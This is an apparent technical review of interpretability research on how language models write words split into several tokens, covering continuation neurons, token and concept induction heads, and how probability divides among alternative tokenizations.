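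Erasure is also an unreliable sign that a word has ended. Feucht and colleagues based a score on erasure and used it to divide text into units. In Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the multi-token sequences they recovered from Llama-2-7b were whole words or names. However, the method found under 2% of all multi-token words. For Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary is four times larger, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names. Many of the others were stretches of text such as "by per capita income".

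### How strong the evidence for these neurons is

The output half of the *st* neuron is easier to establish than the input half, because the output weights of a last-layer neuron show which tokens it favors. Elhage and colleagues checked a neuron this way in a one-layer model. The neuron fired on base64, an encoding that turns data into random-looking letters and digits. Its output weights raised tokens with mixed capitals and lowered common English words, which confirmed the interpretation drawn from the text examples.

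What makes these neurons fire is less certain. In their systematic evaluation, Elhage and colleagues typically looked at about 20 passages where a neuron fired strongly, and accepted an interpretation if it covered at least 80% of the strongest firings. The evaluators saw few passages where a neuron should have fired but didn't. Elhage and colleagues examined their hand-picked late-layer neurons somewhat more closely, but wrote that they would not defend most of their interpretations with much confidence.

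They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations. They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning when it fires strongly would usually keep that meaning when it fires weakly, but further experiments made this less plausible. The *st* neuron could therefore respond to unrelated things at lower activations. *Stragglers* might also just be the most striking word among its top examples.

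The models make this problem worse. Their activation function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax across the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The function makes large values suppress small ones. For example, inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. This encourages the network to give each feature its own neuron, but it also made the models perform worse. Elhage and colleagues fixed that by adding a normalization step after the function, which can scale small activations up again. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to *left* and *right*. Unrelated text was much more common among the neuron's weak activations after normalization than before. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that activations that look suppressed in these models can still affect the output.

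*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) provides a fuller record of when neurons fire in the lower layers of other models. It logged every nonzero activation and counted how many different tokens it took to account for 95% of each neuron's activations. In the largest models, one to five tokens were enough for a substantial share of neurons. A single neuron could therefore plausibly detect a condition as narrow as "the current token is *st*". However, these neurons detect input near the bottom of the network, and the study didn't link them to the next piece of a word.

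### Causal tests in ordinary models

None of the neuron-level experiments from 2025 and 2026 isolates retokenization. Several change neurons and measure the result, but they study the choice of a concept or of an answer's first token:

- *Decoding specialised feature neurons in LLMs with the final projection layer* (2025) reports that forcing a "dog" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B to a fixed activation changes the probability of *dog*. In the assistant version of the model, the same change made it always talk about dogs when asked about its favorite animal.
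- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) covers four models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. The interventions act only at the last token of the prompt, and one of the measures compares the first token of the right answer (*Scar*) with that of a name the model needs on the way to it (*Simba*). They don't act at the next position, where the model computes a continuation.
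- Arora and colleagues controlled whether Llama 3.1 8B favors a singular or plural verb, using about a hundred neurons. Their other main experiment is the one on state capitals, where the answer *Austin* needs only one prediction.

The closest causal result is older and comes from a very small model, Pythia 70M. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a neuron in this model that fires on German text. When they replaced its activation with its average on English text, the loss on German text rose by more than 10%. For a selected set of 189 three-token sequences, the loss more than doubled.

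To find out why, Quirke and colleagues separated the neuron's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later layers. They ran the model with the neuron altered, saved the later layers' activations, and inserted them into a run with the neuron intact. Most of the damage to the selected sequences appeared in this second run, so later layers must use the neuron's signal. They conclude that late neurons detect common German sequences and continue them, but only if the German neuron is active.

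This is much like retokenization, which requires the same preceding tokens to lead to different continuations depending on the context. But the context here is only the language, which isn't enough to distinguish two German words that begin alike. Some of the sequences are probably pieces of single words, since Pythia's tokenizer splits German heavily, but the study doesn't report these separately. Quirke and colleagues also chose sequences that depended strongly on the German neuron, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to German sequences in general.

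The model could already predict the selected sequences early in training, when altering the German neuron made hardly any difference. It later came to depend more on that neuron, without predicting the sequences much better. Quirke and colleagues suspect that this dependence keeps the neurons that continue German sequences from firing by mistake in other text. They also found that the sequences don't line up with individual neurons. This is expected under superposition, and it makes the *st* neuron look less typical.

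The method of Arora and colleagues could test the idea in a current model with little change. They rank neurons by their influence on a difference between two logits, such as those for *is* and *are*. They then replace all other neurons with their averages and compute how much of the original difference the selected ones preserve:

faithfulness = (m(selected) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

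Here m is the average logit difference with only the selected neurons intact, with none intact, or in the full model. Using logit(rag) − logit(al) as the logit difference, on pairs of texts that both end in *st*, would identify the neurons that select between *stragglers* and *stalwarts*. Copying these neurons' activations from one text to the other would then show whether they determine which word the model completes.

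## Copying the rest of a word from earlier in the text

If *stragglers* has already appeared in a text, the model can copy the word's remaining tokens from the earlier occurrence rather than work out from context that *rag* follows *st*. Attention heads do this copying, and there is more causal evidence about them than about the late-layer neurons that continue a partial word.

### The induction circuit

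Llama-2-7b splits *windowpane* into *window*, *p* and *ane*. Suppose the word occurs once in a text and the model has just written *window* again. An induction circuit can supply the rest, using two attention heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head works at every position and adds information about the preceding token to the residual stream. The state at the first *p* then carries a mark for *window*, and the state at *ane* carries a mark for *p*.
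2. An induction head in a later layer works at the second *window*. It attends to positions marked with *window*, which leads it to the first *p*, and it raises the logit of *p*.

At the next step the latest token is *p*, and the same induction head attends to *ane* because of the mark for *p*. The circuit needs two layers because the embeddings of the first *p* and the second *window* have nothing in common (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025), so the first layer has to create the link that the second layer uses.

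Researchers find induction heads by giving a model s random tokens followed by the same tokens again. Nothing but copying can predict the second half. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use the standard measure:

prefix-matching score = average over i of A(s + i, i + 1)

Here A(s + i, i + 1) is a head's attention from the i-th token of the copy to the token that came after it the first time. A perfect induction head scores 1.

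Matching on one token can fail for split words. Many words contain *p* as a piece, so a long text may have several positions marked with *p*, and the head could continue with a piece of the wrong word. Real heads seem to use more than the literal match. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examines 16 heads that copy over long distances in novels, and compares ways of choosing which earlier occurrence of a token to copy from. When the heads were right and another method chose differently, the occurrence the heads chose usually shared no preceding token with the current text, and it usually wasn't the most recent one. Something other than exact wording or recency must have guided the choice.

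The circuit is also more redundant than the two-step description suggests. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much better a model predicts random tokens the second time they appear. Five heads that behave like induction heads accounted for 60.8% of that gain. A larger group of heads, identified from the model's weights alone, accounted for nearly all of it, although most of the additional heads made almost no difference when removed one at a time. The result held in six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In the larger models, the group can include more than half of a layer's heads, so removing it is a less specific test.

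### Copying the word instead of its pieces

A person copying *windowpane* can copy it letter by letter, or recognize the word and write it from memory. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models can copy in two similar ways. Token induction heads, described above, copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads copy a representation of the whole word, which the model must then turn back into tokens.

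The name comes from a theory that people read either by sounding out a word's letters or by recognizing the word as a unit. Some patients with brain injuries can no longer sound words out but can still recognize many words as units, and one of these patients read *canary* aloud as "parrot".

To tell the two kinds of head apart, Feucht and colleagues needed a measurement on which a token induction head would score nothing. Their prompts have two halves. With *windowpane* as the example, and x₁ … xₙ standing for random tokens, the clean prompt is

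x₁ … xₙ *window p ane* | x₁ … xₙ *window*

The corrupted prompt has the same second half, but other random tokens replace the entire first half, which leaves nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token before the second *window* in the clean run, and patched it into the same position in the corrupted run. At that position the model is predicting *window*. They then measured the probability of *p*, one position later:

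concept copying score = average over concepts of [ P(second piece, head patched) − P(second piece, no patch) ]

A token induction head at the patched position carries information about the next token, *window*. This doesn't help predict *p*, because both prompts already contain *window* at the next position. If the patch makes *p* more likely, the head's output must have contained information about the rest of the word.

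For the other score, they put random tokens in place of the concept and measured the first of them at the patched position itself:

token copying score = average over random spans of [ P(first token, head patched) − P(first token, no patch) ]

A random span has no meaning to copy, so a head can only raise this score by copying the token.

### How the information reaches the second piece

The patched head adds its output to the residual stream at the position before *window*. If the head is in layer 14, attention at *window* can read the result from layer 15 onward, and the layers after that can use it to raise *p*. This is the only path in this test, because the corrupted text contains no earlier *windowpane* for another head to look up. The score doesn't show which later heads pass the information on or which components turn it into *p*.

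This path puts late heads at a disadvantage. A head in the last layer can't affect the next position, so its concept copying score is zero whatever it copies, and a head just below it has very few layers through which to affect that position. The token copying score doesn't have this limit because it is measured at the patched position.

The effects of single heads are also tiny. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b is 14.1 (head 1 in layer 14, counting both from zero), with a score of 0.0011. Patching it raises the probability of the second piece by about a tenth of a percentage point on average, roughly ten times the effect of the next-strongest head. Scores this small are enough to rank heads, but changing many heads together gives stronger evidence.

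A head might also pass the test by carrying a list of upcoming tokens without representing any word. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect of each patch on the second of two random tokens. In all four models they studied, the largest effects on this token were at most a third as large as the largest effects on the second piece of a concept.

That control is useful, but it doesn't rule out a head that attends to the ends of words and copies the token there. Such a head would promote the second piece of a two-piece word, because that piece is also the last, but it would have no word ending to attend to in a random sequence. The translation experiments described below are better evidence against this possibility.

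Most of the 1,024 concepts in the test were names, such as *Paul Chambers*, taken from a collection of factual statements. Based on their token erasure results, Feucht and colleagues argue that models process names the same way as ordinary words split into several tokens.

### Where the two kinds of head sit

In the four models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b), the 16 strongest concept heads are mostly in the early-middle layers. The strongest token heads are more scattered and more often in late layers. The concept score puts late heads at a disadvantage, which may explain part of that difference. Few heads rank high on both lists. The two scores are uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models.

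The heads also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy *windowpane*, its token heads attend to *window*, the next token to copy, while its concept heads attend to *ane*, the end of the word, where the word-level representation usually is.

Across all heads in Llama-2-7b, the token copying score correlated with attention to the next token (r = 0.63), and the concept copying score correlated with attention to the last token of a concept (r = 0.44). Both correlations were significant in every model, but attention to word endings accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in concept copying scores. Feucht and colleagues point out that attention may spread over several pieces of a word, because a model can predict *windowpane* from *window* and *p* and already treat those two pieces as a concept.

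Some heads copy both tokens and whole words. Head 11.2 has the third-highest token copying score in Llama-2-7b but also attends to *ane*. Head 13.23 is a concept head that also attends somewhat to the next token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads scored high on token copying earlier in training, so concept heads may develop out of token copying heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

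### Removing each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues then tested what models lose without these heads. A typical prompt listed ten French words and their English translations, and stopped before the tenth translation. Other versions asked for synonyms, antonyms, capitalized words or exact copies. The researchers replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their averages over ordinary text and ran 1,024 prompts per task. These are the results for Llama-2-7b:

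| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying or capitalizing English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words when either route is removed, because it can use the other. Only the token route works for nonsense, which has no meaning, while translation depends on the concept route because the original and translated words share no tokens.

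Without 32 of its token heads, Llama-2-7b also began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy, such as by turning "in many cases" into "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a single line that does the same thing. These are selected examples, and none of the other three models produced equivalent code, but they are what the theory predicts for a model that has kept the meaning of the text but lost its exact tokens.

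The separation is less clear in the other models. Removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7b also made it worse at copying nonsense. In Pythia, removing token heads also hurt performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result. They suspect that its two routes are partly fused, because Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion.

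A more important limitation for understanding how models write split words is that the researchers counted an answer as correct if its first token was right. They also left out word pairs that share a first token. Removing heads therefore shows which ones a model needs to start the right word, but not whether it needs the same ones to finish it.

### Words that split differently in two languages

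French *pommes de terre* takes four pieces, and English *potatoes* takes two, *pot* and *atoes*. A token induction head can copy only what is in the text, and none of the French pieces is the right start for the English word. Translating piece by piece would also fail, because *ommes* has no English equivalent and four pieces can't be matched one to one with two. The model has to combine the French pieces into a meaning first and then split the English word from scratch. Concept heads can connect these steps by reading the combined representation at the end of the French expression and moving it to the position where the English word begins.

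The number of tokens in a word seems to matter. Feucht and colleagues found that removing concept heads damaged translation less for single-token French words than for words of two or three tokens. Token heads may help when a whole word is one token.

They also tested what the concept heads carry by taking the outputs of Llama-2-7b's top 80 concept heads on a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt and patching them into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. When the Spanish word was *niño* ("child"), the model wrote the Chinese word for *child*. In the talk *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, Feucht (2026) reports that the model gave the patched concept almost 40% of the time, close to its normal accuracy on Japanese-to-Chinese translation.

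A head that copied the last Spanish piece could not easily have this effect, since the Chinese answer shares no pieces with the Spanish word. The heads must carry something closer to the word's meaning, not tied to one language. A different group, function vector heads, carries information about the task. Patching these from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model answer in English while keeping the German word's meaning. But the same intervention failed to turn Chinese answers into Italian, and in both Llama models the strongest concept head is also the strongest function vector head, so the two groups don't completely separate meaning from task.

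The researchers repeated the patch at every token the model generated, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can write all the pieces of a word after receiving its meaning once.

### From the copied word to its pieces

More than half of Llama-2-7b's layers come after a concept head in layer 14. These later layers have to turn the copied representation into a preference for the token *window*, because the whole word has no logit of its own. In translation, they also have to combine the representation with the output language.

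The heads' weights offer another way to see what they copy. Each head has a matrix V that reads from a state and a matrix O that writes the result to the residual stream. Adding up the products for the top concept heads gives a "concept lens":

L = sum over the top concept heads of O · V

Multiplying a state by L extracts what these heads would copy from it if they attended only to that position. In an example on the project's website, Feucht and colleagues applied L to the state at *inals*, the last piece of *cardinals*, and then used the logit lens. The resulting words were about sports, the Catholic Church or birds, depending on the text. So the heads copy the word's meaning, which the model has already computed from context, and not just the token *inals*.

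Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this more systematically with analogies such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* = *Beijing*. They took each word's vector from its last token in Llama-2-7b and checked whether the word nearest to the result was the right one. They got 47% right with the raw vectors and 80% after multiplying the vectors by the concept lens. A lens built from token heads worked better for analogies about spelling, such as *coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing*. Concept heads seem to pass on mostly meaning, so the rest of the network has to supply the spelling.

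Once the model has written *window* in ordinary copying, it could predict *p* in at least three ways. Attention could read the copied representation left at the previous position, the path that the concept copying score isolates. The concept heads could attend to the earlier *ane* and copy the word again. Or a token induction head could find the earlier *window* and copy the *p* after it. The first two would still need late-layer components, perhaps neurons like the one that links *st* to *rag*, to turn the word into its next piece. None of these experiments measures how much each path contributes when a model copies a word normally.

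### An acronym written letter by letter

In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo traced how GPT-2 Small produces a complete output of several tokens. Given a prompt like "The Cane Knee Lender (", the model writes *C*, *K* and *L* as separate tokens. Each noun in the prompt is split into two tokens, a capital letter with a space before it and the rest of the word. The 800 prompts used unlikely combinations of nouns, so the model couldn't have memorized the acronyms.

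The researchers located the relevant heads by patching in activations from runs on altered prompts, in which they changed the word that supplies the next letter, the words before it, or the letters the model had already written. Four heads, 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4, mattered most for all three letters. When the model has written *CK*, head 8.11 attends mainly from *K* to the initial of *Lender* and raises the logit of *L*. Even without a prompt, the weights of the four heads together show the same operation, converting a capital letter that has a space before it into the same letter without the space.

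These "letter mover" heads find the right word largely from the last letter written, much as an induction head uses the latest token to find its place. Replacing *CK* with *BJ* disrupted the prediction of *L* more than replacing *Cane* and *Knee* with other words did. The model also gets some information about the previous word through a weaker and more diffuse path, which begins with heads that attend to the preceding token.

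The model has no previous letter to use when it writes *C*, so it has to rely on position. One clue is how much attention certain heads pay to the start of the text. This attention falls with distance from the start. The researchers swapped these attention values and the position vectors between the initials of the first and third words. On average, the model then predicted the third word's initial first.

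Information about each letter stays at the position of that word's initial through the early layers and appears at the last position from about layer 8, so the model looks up each letter when it has to predict it. With the outputs of all but eight attention heads replaced by their averages, GPT-2 did the task as well as before, or slightly better. No step in this circuit requires a representation of the whole acronym.

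The acronym task is easier than writing *stragglers* because the prompt contains every letter in order. To spell a word that isn't in the text, a model must get the pieces from its weights. The MLPs played no relevant part in producing the acronym, as the researchers expected for a task that mostly moves information between positions. The acronym circuit shows that a small model can produce a multi-token answer one lookup at a time, using its earlier output as a guide, but it doesn't show that the model writes ordinary words this way.

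### Later work on concept heads

Concept heads don't seem to depend on a full set of strong token heads, although some in OLMo-2-7b developed out of token heads. In a 2026 conference paper, Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model that got no training signal from the 31.7% of its training text made up of tokens it could predict by repeating an earlier pair. The model still developed concept heads, though only one of its heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in an ordinary model with the same design.

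According to the same study, some token matching may survive because models also need previous-token heads for detokenization, and these heads supply the marks that induction heads use. When the researchers patched the output of a layer with these heads from a partly trained model into an untrained one, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The increase was small, but the untrained model's heads had never learned to copy anything.

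Other recent studies fit the dual-route account without testing it directly. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) reuses the Llama-2-7b heads that Feucht and colleagues identified, and finds that induction heads respond most strongly when a repeated phrase keeps its exact wording. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) finds that the heads most relevant to translation in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B are largely the same for different language pairs, with Hebrew and Hindi differing most. This overlap would be expected if the heads carry meanings that are independent of language. But the study selected heads for their effect on translation, so some may represent the task rather than the word.

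In the most detailed follow-up, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used short texts in which a technician is *he*, a customer is *she*, and the model has to continue "The technician said that". They expected a concept route to retrieve the technician's pronoun and a token route to repeat the most recent pronoun. They patched heads between versions of the texts with the sentences in different orders, then removed the highest-scoring heads on 50 new examples for each route.

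In several models, the concept route depended mostly on a few heads. Removing 11 of them cut accuracy from 94% to 16% in OLMo-2-1B, while removing 11 random heads had little effect. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. Its accuracy fell only from 100% to 96%, no more than with random heads. The token route was spread across more heads. It took the removal of 72 heads to lower OLMo-2-1B's accuracy by 36 points, and removing 61 hardly changed OLMo-2-13B's. In two models, removing token heads improved accuracy. It rose from 46% to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B after one head was removed, and from 48% to 76% in Llama-3.1-8B after 21. The two routes can therefore compete, although they lead to the same answer when a model copies an English word.

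These may not be the same concept heads. Trinley and colleagues identified theirs by which pronoun the heads favored, and every pronoun in the study is a single token, so there was no second token to measure. They left out *xe*, *xem* and *xyr*, which tokenizers usually split, and say they can't tell whether models use the same mechanisms for those pronouns.

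## How probability divides among different splits of one word

The heads and neurons described so far help a model produce the sequence of pieces its tokenizer would return, but the vocabulary usually allows other sequences for the same word. A model can write *nappies* as *n*, *app* and *ies*, as the tokenizer does, or as *nap* and *pies*, and a reader sees the same text either way.

*Nappies* has two possible first pieces, so its probability divides between *n* and *nap*. The reverse happens with *stragglers* and *stalwarts*, whose probabilities add up in the score for *st* because they share that first piece.

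### Calculating the probability of a word

Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, score a single split T with the chain rule. They multiply the probabilities of its pieces t₁ to tₙ, each given the preceding text c and the pieces already written:

P(T) = p(t₁ | c) × p(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of a string is the sum of P(T) over all its splits T. In a toy vocabulary of *a*, *ab*, *b*, *c*, *ca* and *cab*, the string *cab* has four splits: *cab*, *ca|b*, *c|ab* and *c|a|b*.

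This sum also includes longer words that begin with the same letters. To get the probability of one complete word, each split needs another factor, E(T), which is the probability that the word ends after its last piece:

P(word) = sum over all splits T of P(T) × E(T)

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a word ends only when the model generates the next token. E(T) is therefore the total probability, after the word's last piece, of tokens that begin with a space or punctuation mark or that end the text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity for whole texts, where the probability of stopping after a string is the probability of exactly that string divided by the total probability of all strings that begin with it.

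The preceding word needs the same treatment, because if c ends in *the*, the next token could still extend it to *them*. The probability of *nappies* given that *the* is complete is P(word) divided by the probability that *the* ends there. This division changes the total but not each split's share of it.

With invented numbers, and ignoring all other splits, *nappies* might look like this:

| Split | Calculation | P(T) |
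|---|---|---|
| *n*, *app*, *ies* | 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.90 | 0.09 |
| *nap*, *pies* | 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.0005 |

The canonical split accounts for 0.09/0.0905, or 99.4%, of the total. If the word then ends with probability 0.95 after *ies* and 0.80 after *pies*, the two products become 0.0855 and 0.0004, and the canonical share rises to 99.5%. Including the ending probability makes little difference here because hardly any longer word begins with *nappies*.

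It matters more for *nap*. If the word ends after that token 60% of the time, the word *nap* itself accounts for 0.006 of the token's 0.01 probability, *nappies* for 0.0005, and words such as *napkin* for the rest. The probability of a first token is therefore a poor measure of how likely any one word is.

### Why the canonical split dominates

Developers run the tokenizer over the text before training. It splits every ordinary occurrence of *nappies* into *n*, *app*, *ies*, so training rewards the model for starting this word with *n*, not for predicting *pies* after *nap*. A model that had learned this perfectly would give the split *nap*, *pies* a probability of zero.

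The softmax can't output an exact zero, so every possible split of a word gets at least a little probability. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count 52 ways to split the word *Tokens* with Llama 2's vocabulary and more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split their paper's abstract. For *Tokens*, the canonical split holds nearly all the probability.

To reach such a share, a model has to learn how the tokenizer splits each word, and the splits can be hard to predict. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, GPT-2's tokenizer splits *Thing* into *T* and *hing*, although *Th* and *ing* are both in the vocabulary. A model has far fewer chances to learn the split of a rare word than of a common one, and for a new misspelling it can only generalize from similar strings. The canonical share should therefore be lower for rare words and new misspellings.

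### Measurements on existing text

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, made one of the first estimates of how much probability the other splits hold. They trained English and German models on news, sampled 128 splits of each test document, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On new English news articles, counting the other splits lowered perplexity only slightly, from 22.62 to 22.56 at best. It helped more on text unlike the training data, lowering perplexity by up to 1.9% on scientific abstracts and 0.9% on German web pages.

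Earlier work used a tokenizer that assigns its own probabilities to splits, which byte-pair encoding doesn't do. Chirkova and colleagues therefore developed a method that works with any tokenizer and applied it to GPT-2 and to BLOOM, a multilingual model. The method goes through a text roughly word by word, uses the model to score the possible splits of each word, and samples one. Counting all splits usually improved the score of a text by less than 0.5%. The largest gains were 2.0% for GPT-2, on transcripts of White House speeches, and 1.3% for BLOOM, on Twitter posts and on Basque.

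These percentages refer to the logarithm of the probability, which hides large differences for individual words. If the canonical split holds only half of a word's probability, counting the others improves that word's score by just one bit. The breakdown by word for GPT-2 on Wikipedia is more informative:

| Share held by the default split | Proportion of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Over 99.9% | 90% | *amphibians*, *resemble* |
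| 99–99.9% | 6.1% | *crocodiles*, *precursors* |
| 90–99% | 2.2% | *warships*, *redemption* |
| 50–90% | 0.7% | *ironclad*, *paedomorphic* |
| Under 50% | 0.7% | *semiaquatic*, *temnospondyls* |

The top row includes very common words such as *are* and *the*, which GPT-2 encodes as single tokens. The canonical share is probably lower for split words, but Chirkova and colleagues don't report separate figures for them.

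Geh and colleagues found words for which the canonical split isn't the most likely one. Gemma's tokenizer splits *tongueless* into *tong*, *uel* and *ess*, and the model gives that split 47.4% of the word's probability. The more natural *tongue* and *less* gets 51.8%. For the odd string *Hypnopaturist*, the canonical *Hyp*, *nop*, *atu*, *rist* gets 0.04%, and *Hyp*, *no*, *patu*, *rist* gets 99.48%. The two splits of *tongueless* differ at the first piece, while those of *Hypnopaturist* both start with *Hyp* and first differ at the second.

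A low canonical share for a longer passage may have little to do with how its words are split. Vieira and colleagues show a short Wikipedia passage about an actor for which GPT-2 gives the canonical split only 2.7% of the probability, making it the fourth most likely. Most of the leading alternatives split the words in the same way and differ in how they split line breaks, spaces and punctuation.

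The evidence on misspellings is less direct. When Chirkova and colleagues sampled splits with GPT-2, 4.2% of words in Twitter posts had a non-default split, compared with 0.9% on Wikipedia. Tweets contain many misspellings, but also slang, names and symbols, so the difference can't be attributed to typos alone.

### Prompts that stop in the middle of a word

A user can also force a model onto an unusual split. Suppose the user wants the model to finish the word *nappies*, and the prompt ends in *nap*, which the tokenizer makes a single token. The model can then complete the word only with a split that did not appear in its training data, and in the invented example it writes *pies* just 5% of the time.

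The model's own probabilities imply a much higher chance of *nappies*, about 82%. Before the word starts, text beginning with *nap* has a probability of about 0.11. This is the sum of 0.10 (0.20 × 0.50) for *n* followed by *app* and 0.01 for the token *nap*. *Nappies* accounts for 0.0905 of that total. The chance is lower after the prompt because its last token has ruled out the usual way of splitting the word.

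*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) calls this the prompt boundary problem. One remedy is to calculate probabilities for characters instead of tokens, by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that fit the letters typed so far. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) provides algorithms for this.

### How often models write another split

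Scoring existing text shows how much probability a model gives to other splits, but not how often it writes them. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*. They asked commercial and open models to translate, spell-check or rephrase short Wikipedia texts, with 100 prompts for each task and language, and ran every prompt 100 times. They then looked for outputs with identical text but different numbers of tokens.

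In German, every model except Gemini produced identical text with different token counts in at least one task. Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters did so regularly in all three tasks. Gemini also wrote some non-canonical output, but in less than 1% of cases. The problem was more common in languages with fewer speakers online. In Turkish and Swahili, one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models produced the same text with different token counts for at least 7% of prompts. Because customers pay per token, identical German outputs could differ in price by up to 15%. The method undercounts the problem because it misses different splits with the same number of tokens.

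In one example from the study, a translation by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took 26 tokens in one run and 28 in another because the model split *südöstlichen* ("southeastern") and *Brasilien* differently. At least one split of each word must be non-canonical, yet the model still finished both words correctly. It can't have done this by repeating a memorized token sequence, since training text normally contains each word in only one split. It could have used the word's spelling, other words with the same pieces, or a representation of the whole word. The study examined only outputs, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

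Rare departures from the canonical split add up over a long text. Geh and colleagues had models write without a prompt and found that the proportion of fully canonical outputs fell as the texts got longer. Most of the exceptions were code or text in languages other than English. Vieira and colleagues estimated Z, the probability that a whole text generated without a prompt is canonical. They proved that restricting a model to canonical texts lowers its loss by −log₂ Z bits per text. The reduction was 1.4 bits for Llama-3.1-8B, which implies that about 38% of its texts are canonical. It was 0.8–0.9 bits for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, or 54–57% of texts, and 1.5 bits for the 1-billion-parameter one, or 35%.

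These figures are compatible with the much better ones for single words, because small risks accumulate over a long text. If each token had a 0.4% chance of breaking the canonical split, only 37% of 250-token texts would keep it throughout. Models may give non-canonical splits even less probability when the text was written by people. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* reports that preventing OLMo 2 models from choosing any next token that would make the split non-canonical lowered the loss by 0.00029 nats per byte in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 0.00021 in the 7-billion-parameter one. If a token averages four bytes, the models had put roughly 0.1% of their probability on such tokens at each step.

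### Blocking the other splits

Vieira and colleagues regard this probability as an error, because the tokenizer would never produce those sequences. They compare two ways to remove it. The local method blocks, at each step, any token that would break the canonical split. In the invented example, it blocks *pies* after *nap*, and the freed probability goes to the other continuations of *nap*. *Nappies* then has a probability of 0.09 instead of 0.0905, and words like *napkin* gain, although nothing in the text has made them more likely.

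The global method avoids this distortion by keeping only complete texts that are canonical and scaling up their probabilities by the same factor, 1/Z. Doing this exactly requires discarding every non-canonical text and starting again, which is slow if Z is small. In practice, the local method worked nearly as well, and on Wikipedia text it usually reduced the loss more.

When Chatzi and colleagues blocked the other splits, models performed about as well on a range of language tasks as they do in ordinary generation. This suggests that models gain little from being able to split a word in several ways.

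Geh and colleagues argue, in contrast, that the other splits contain useful information. They had models answer multiple-choice questions by scoring each answer over a sample of its splits instead of only the canonical one. Llama2-7B's accuracy on one set of science questions rose from 30.8% to 33.1%. But the gain appeared only with a limited number of samples, a number the researchers tuned on separate questions, and it shrank as the estimate approached the true sum over all splits. The benefit therefore comes from giving unusual splits more weight than the model does. Accuracy fell in one of the nine combinations of model and test.

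### Adding a whole-word token as a competitor

Researchers can also give a word another possible first token by adding one to the vocabulary. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, the new whole-word token competes directly with the word's usual first piece because the model chooses between them at the same step.

When the next word in English Wikipedia was one of the added words, the model's top prediction was the new token 17.1% of the time and the old first piece 11.3% of the time, for a total of 28.4%. In Arabic, the figures were 40.2% and 1.2%, for a total of 41.4%, so the new token had almost completely replaced the old piece.

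The unmodified model had chosen the correct first piece in 32.2% of the English cases, more than the two competitors combined. Dividing a word's probability between two tokens may explain part of this difference. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.30 and its closest rival has 0.20. If the word's probability divides into 0.16 for the new token and 0.14 for the old piece, the rival becomes the most likely choice. But the comparison somewhat favors the original model, because it was also counted as correct when it chose the right first piece but would have gone on to write another word.

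A badly placed token can also take probability from unrelated words. When Kaplan and colleagues built the new columns by averaging the vectors of each word's pieces, the model's accuracy on all Arabic text fell from 53.5% to 21.1%. When they built the columns from the model's own word-level representations, accuracy was 53.2%.

However, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the new columns and then refined them with training that favored the new tokens, while the column for the old first piece stayed fixed. The results show that a whole-word token can take over from a first piece, but not how an unmodified model divides probability between two splits it already has.

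### Re-splitting the input

Experimenters can also change how the text that a model reads is split. If a model represents a word independently of its pieces, this should make little difference. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tests models on the same tasks with different splits of the input and finds them robust to non-canonical ones. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that this robustness depends on the language.

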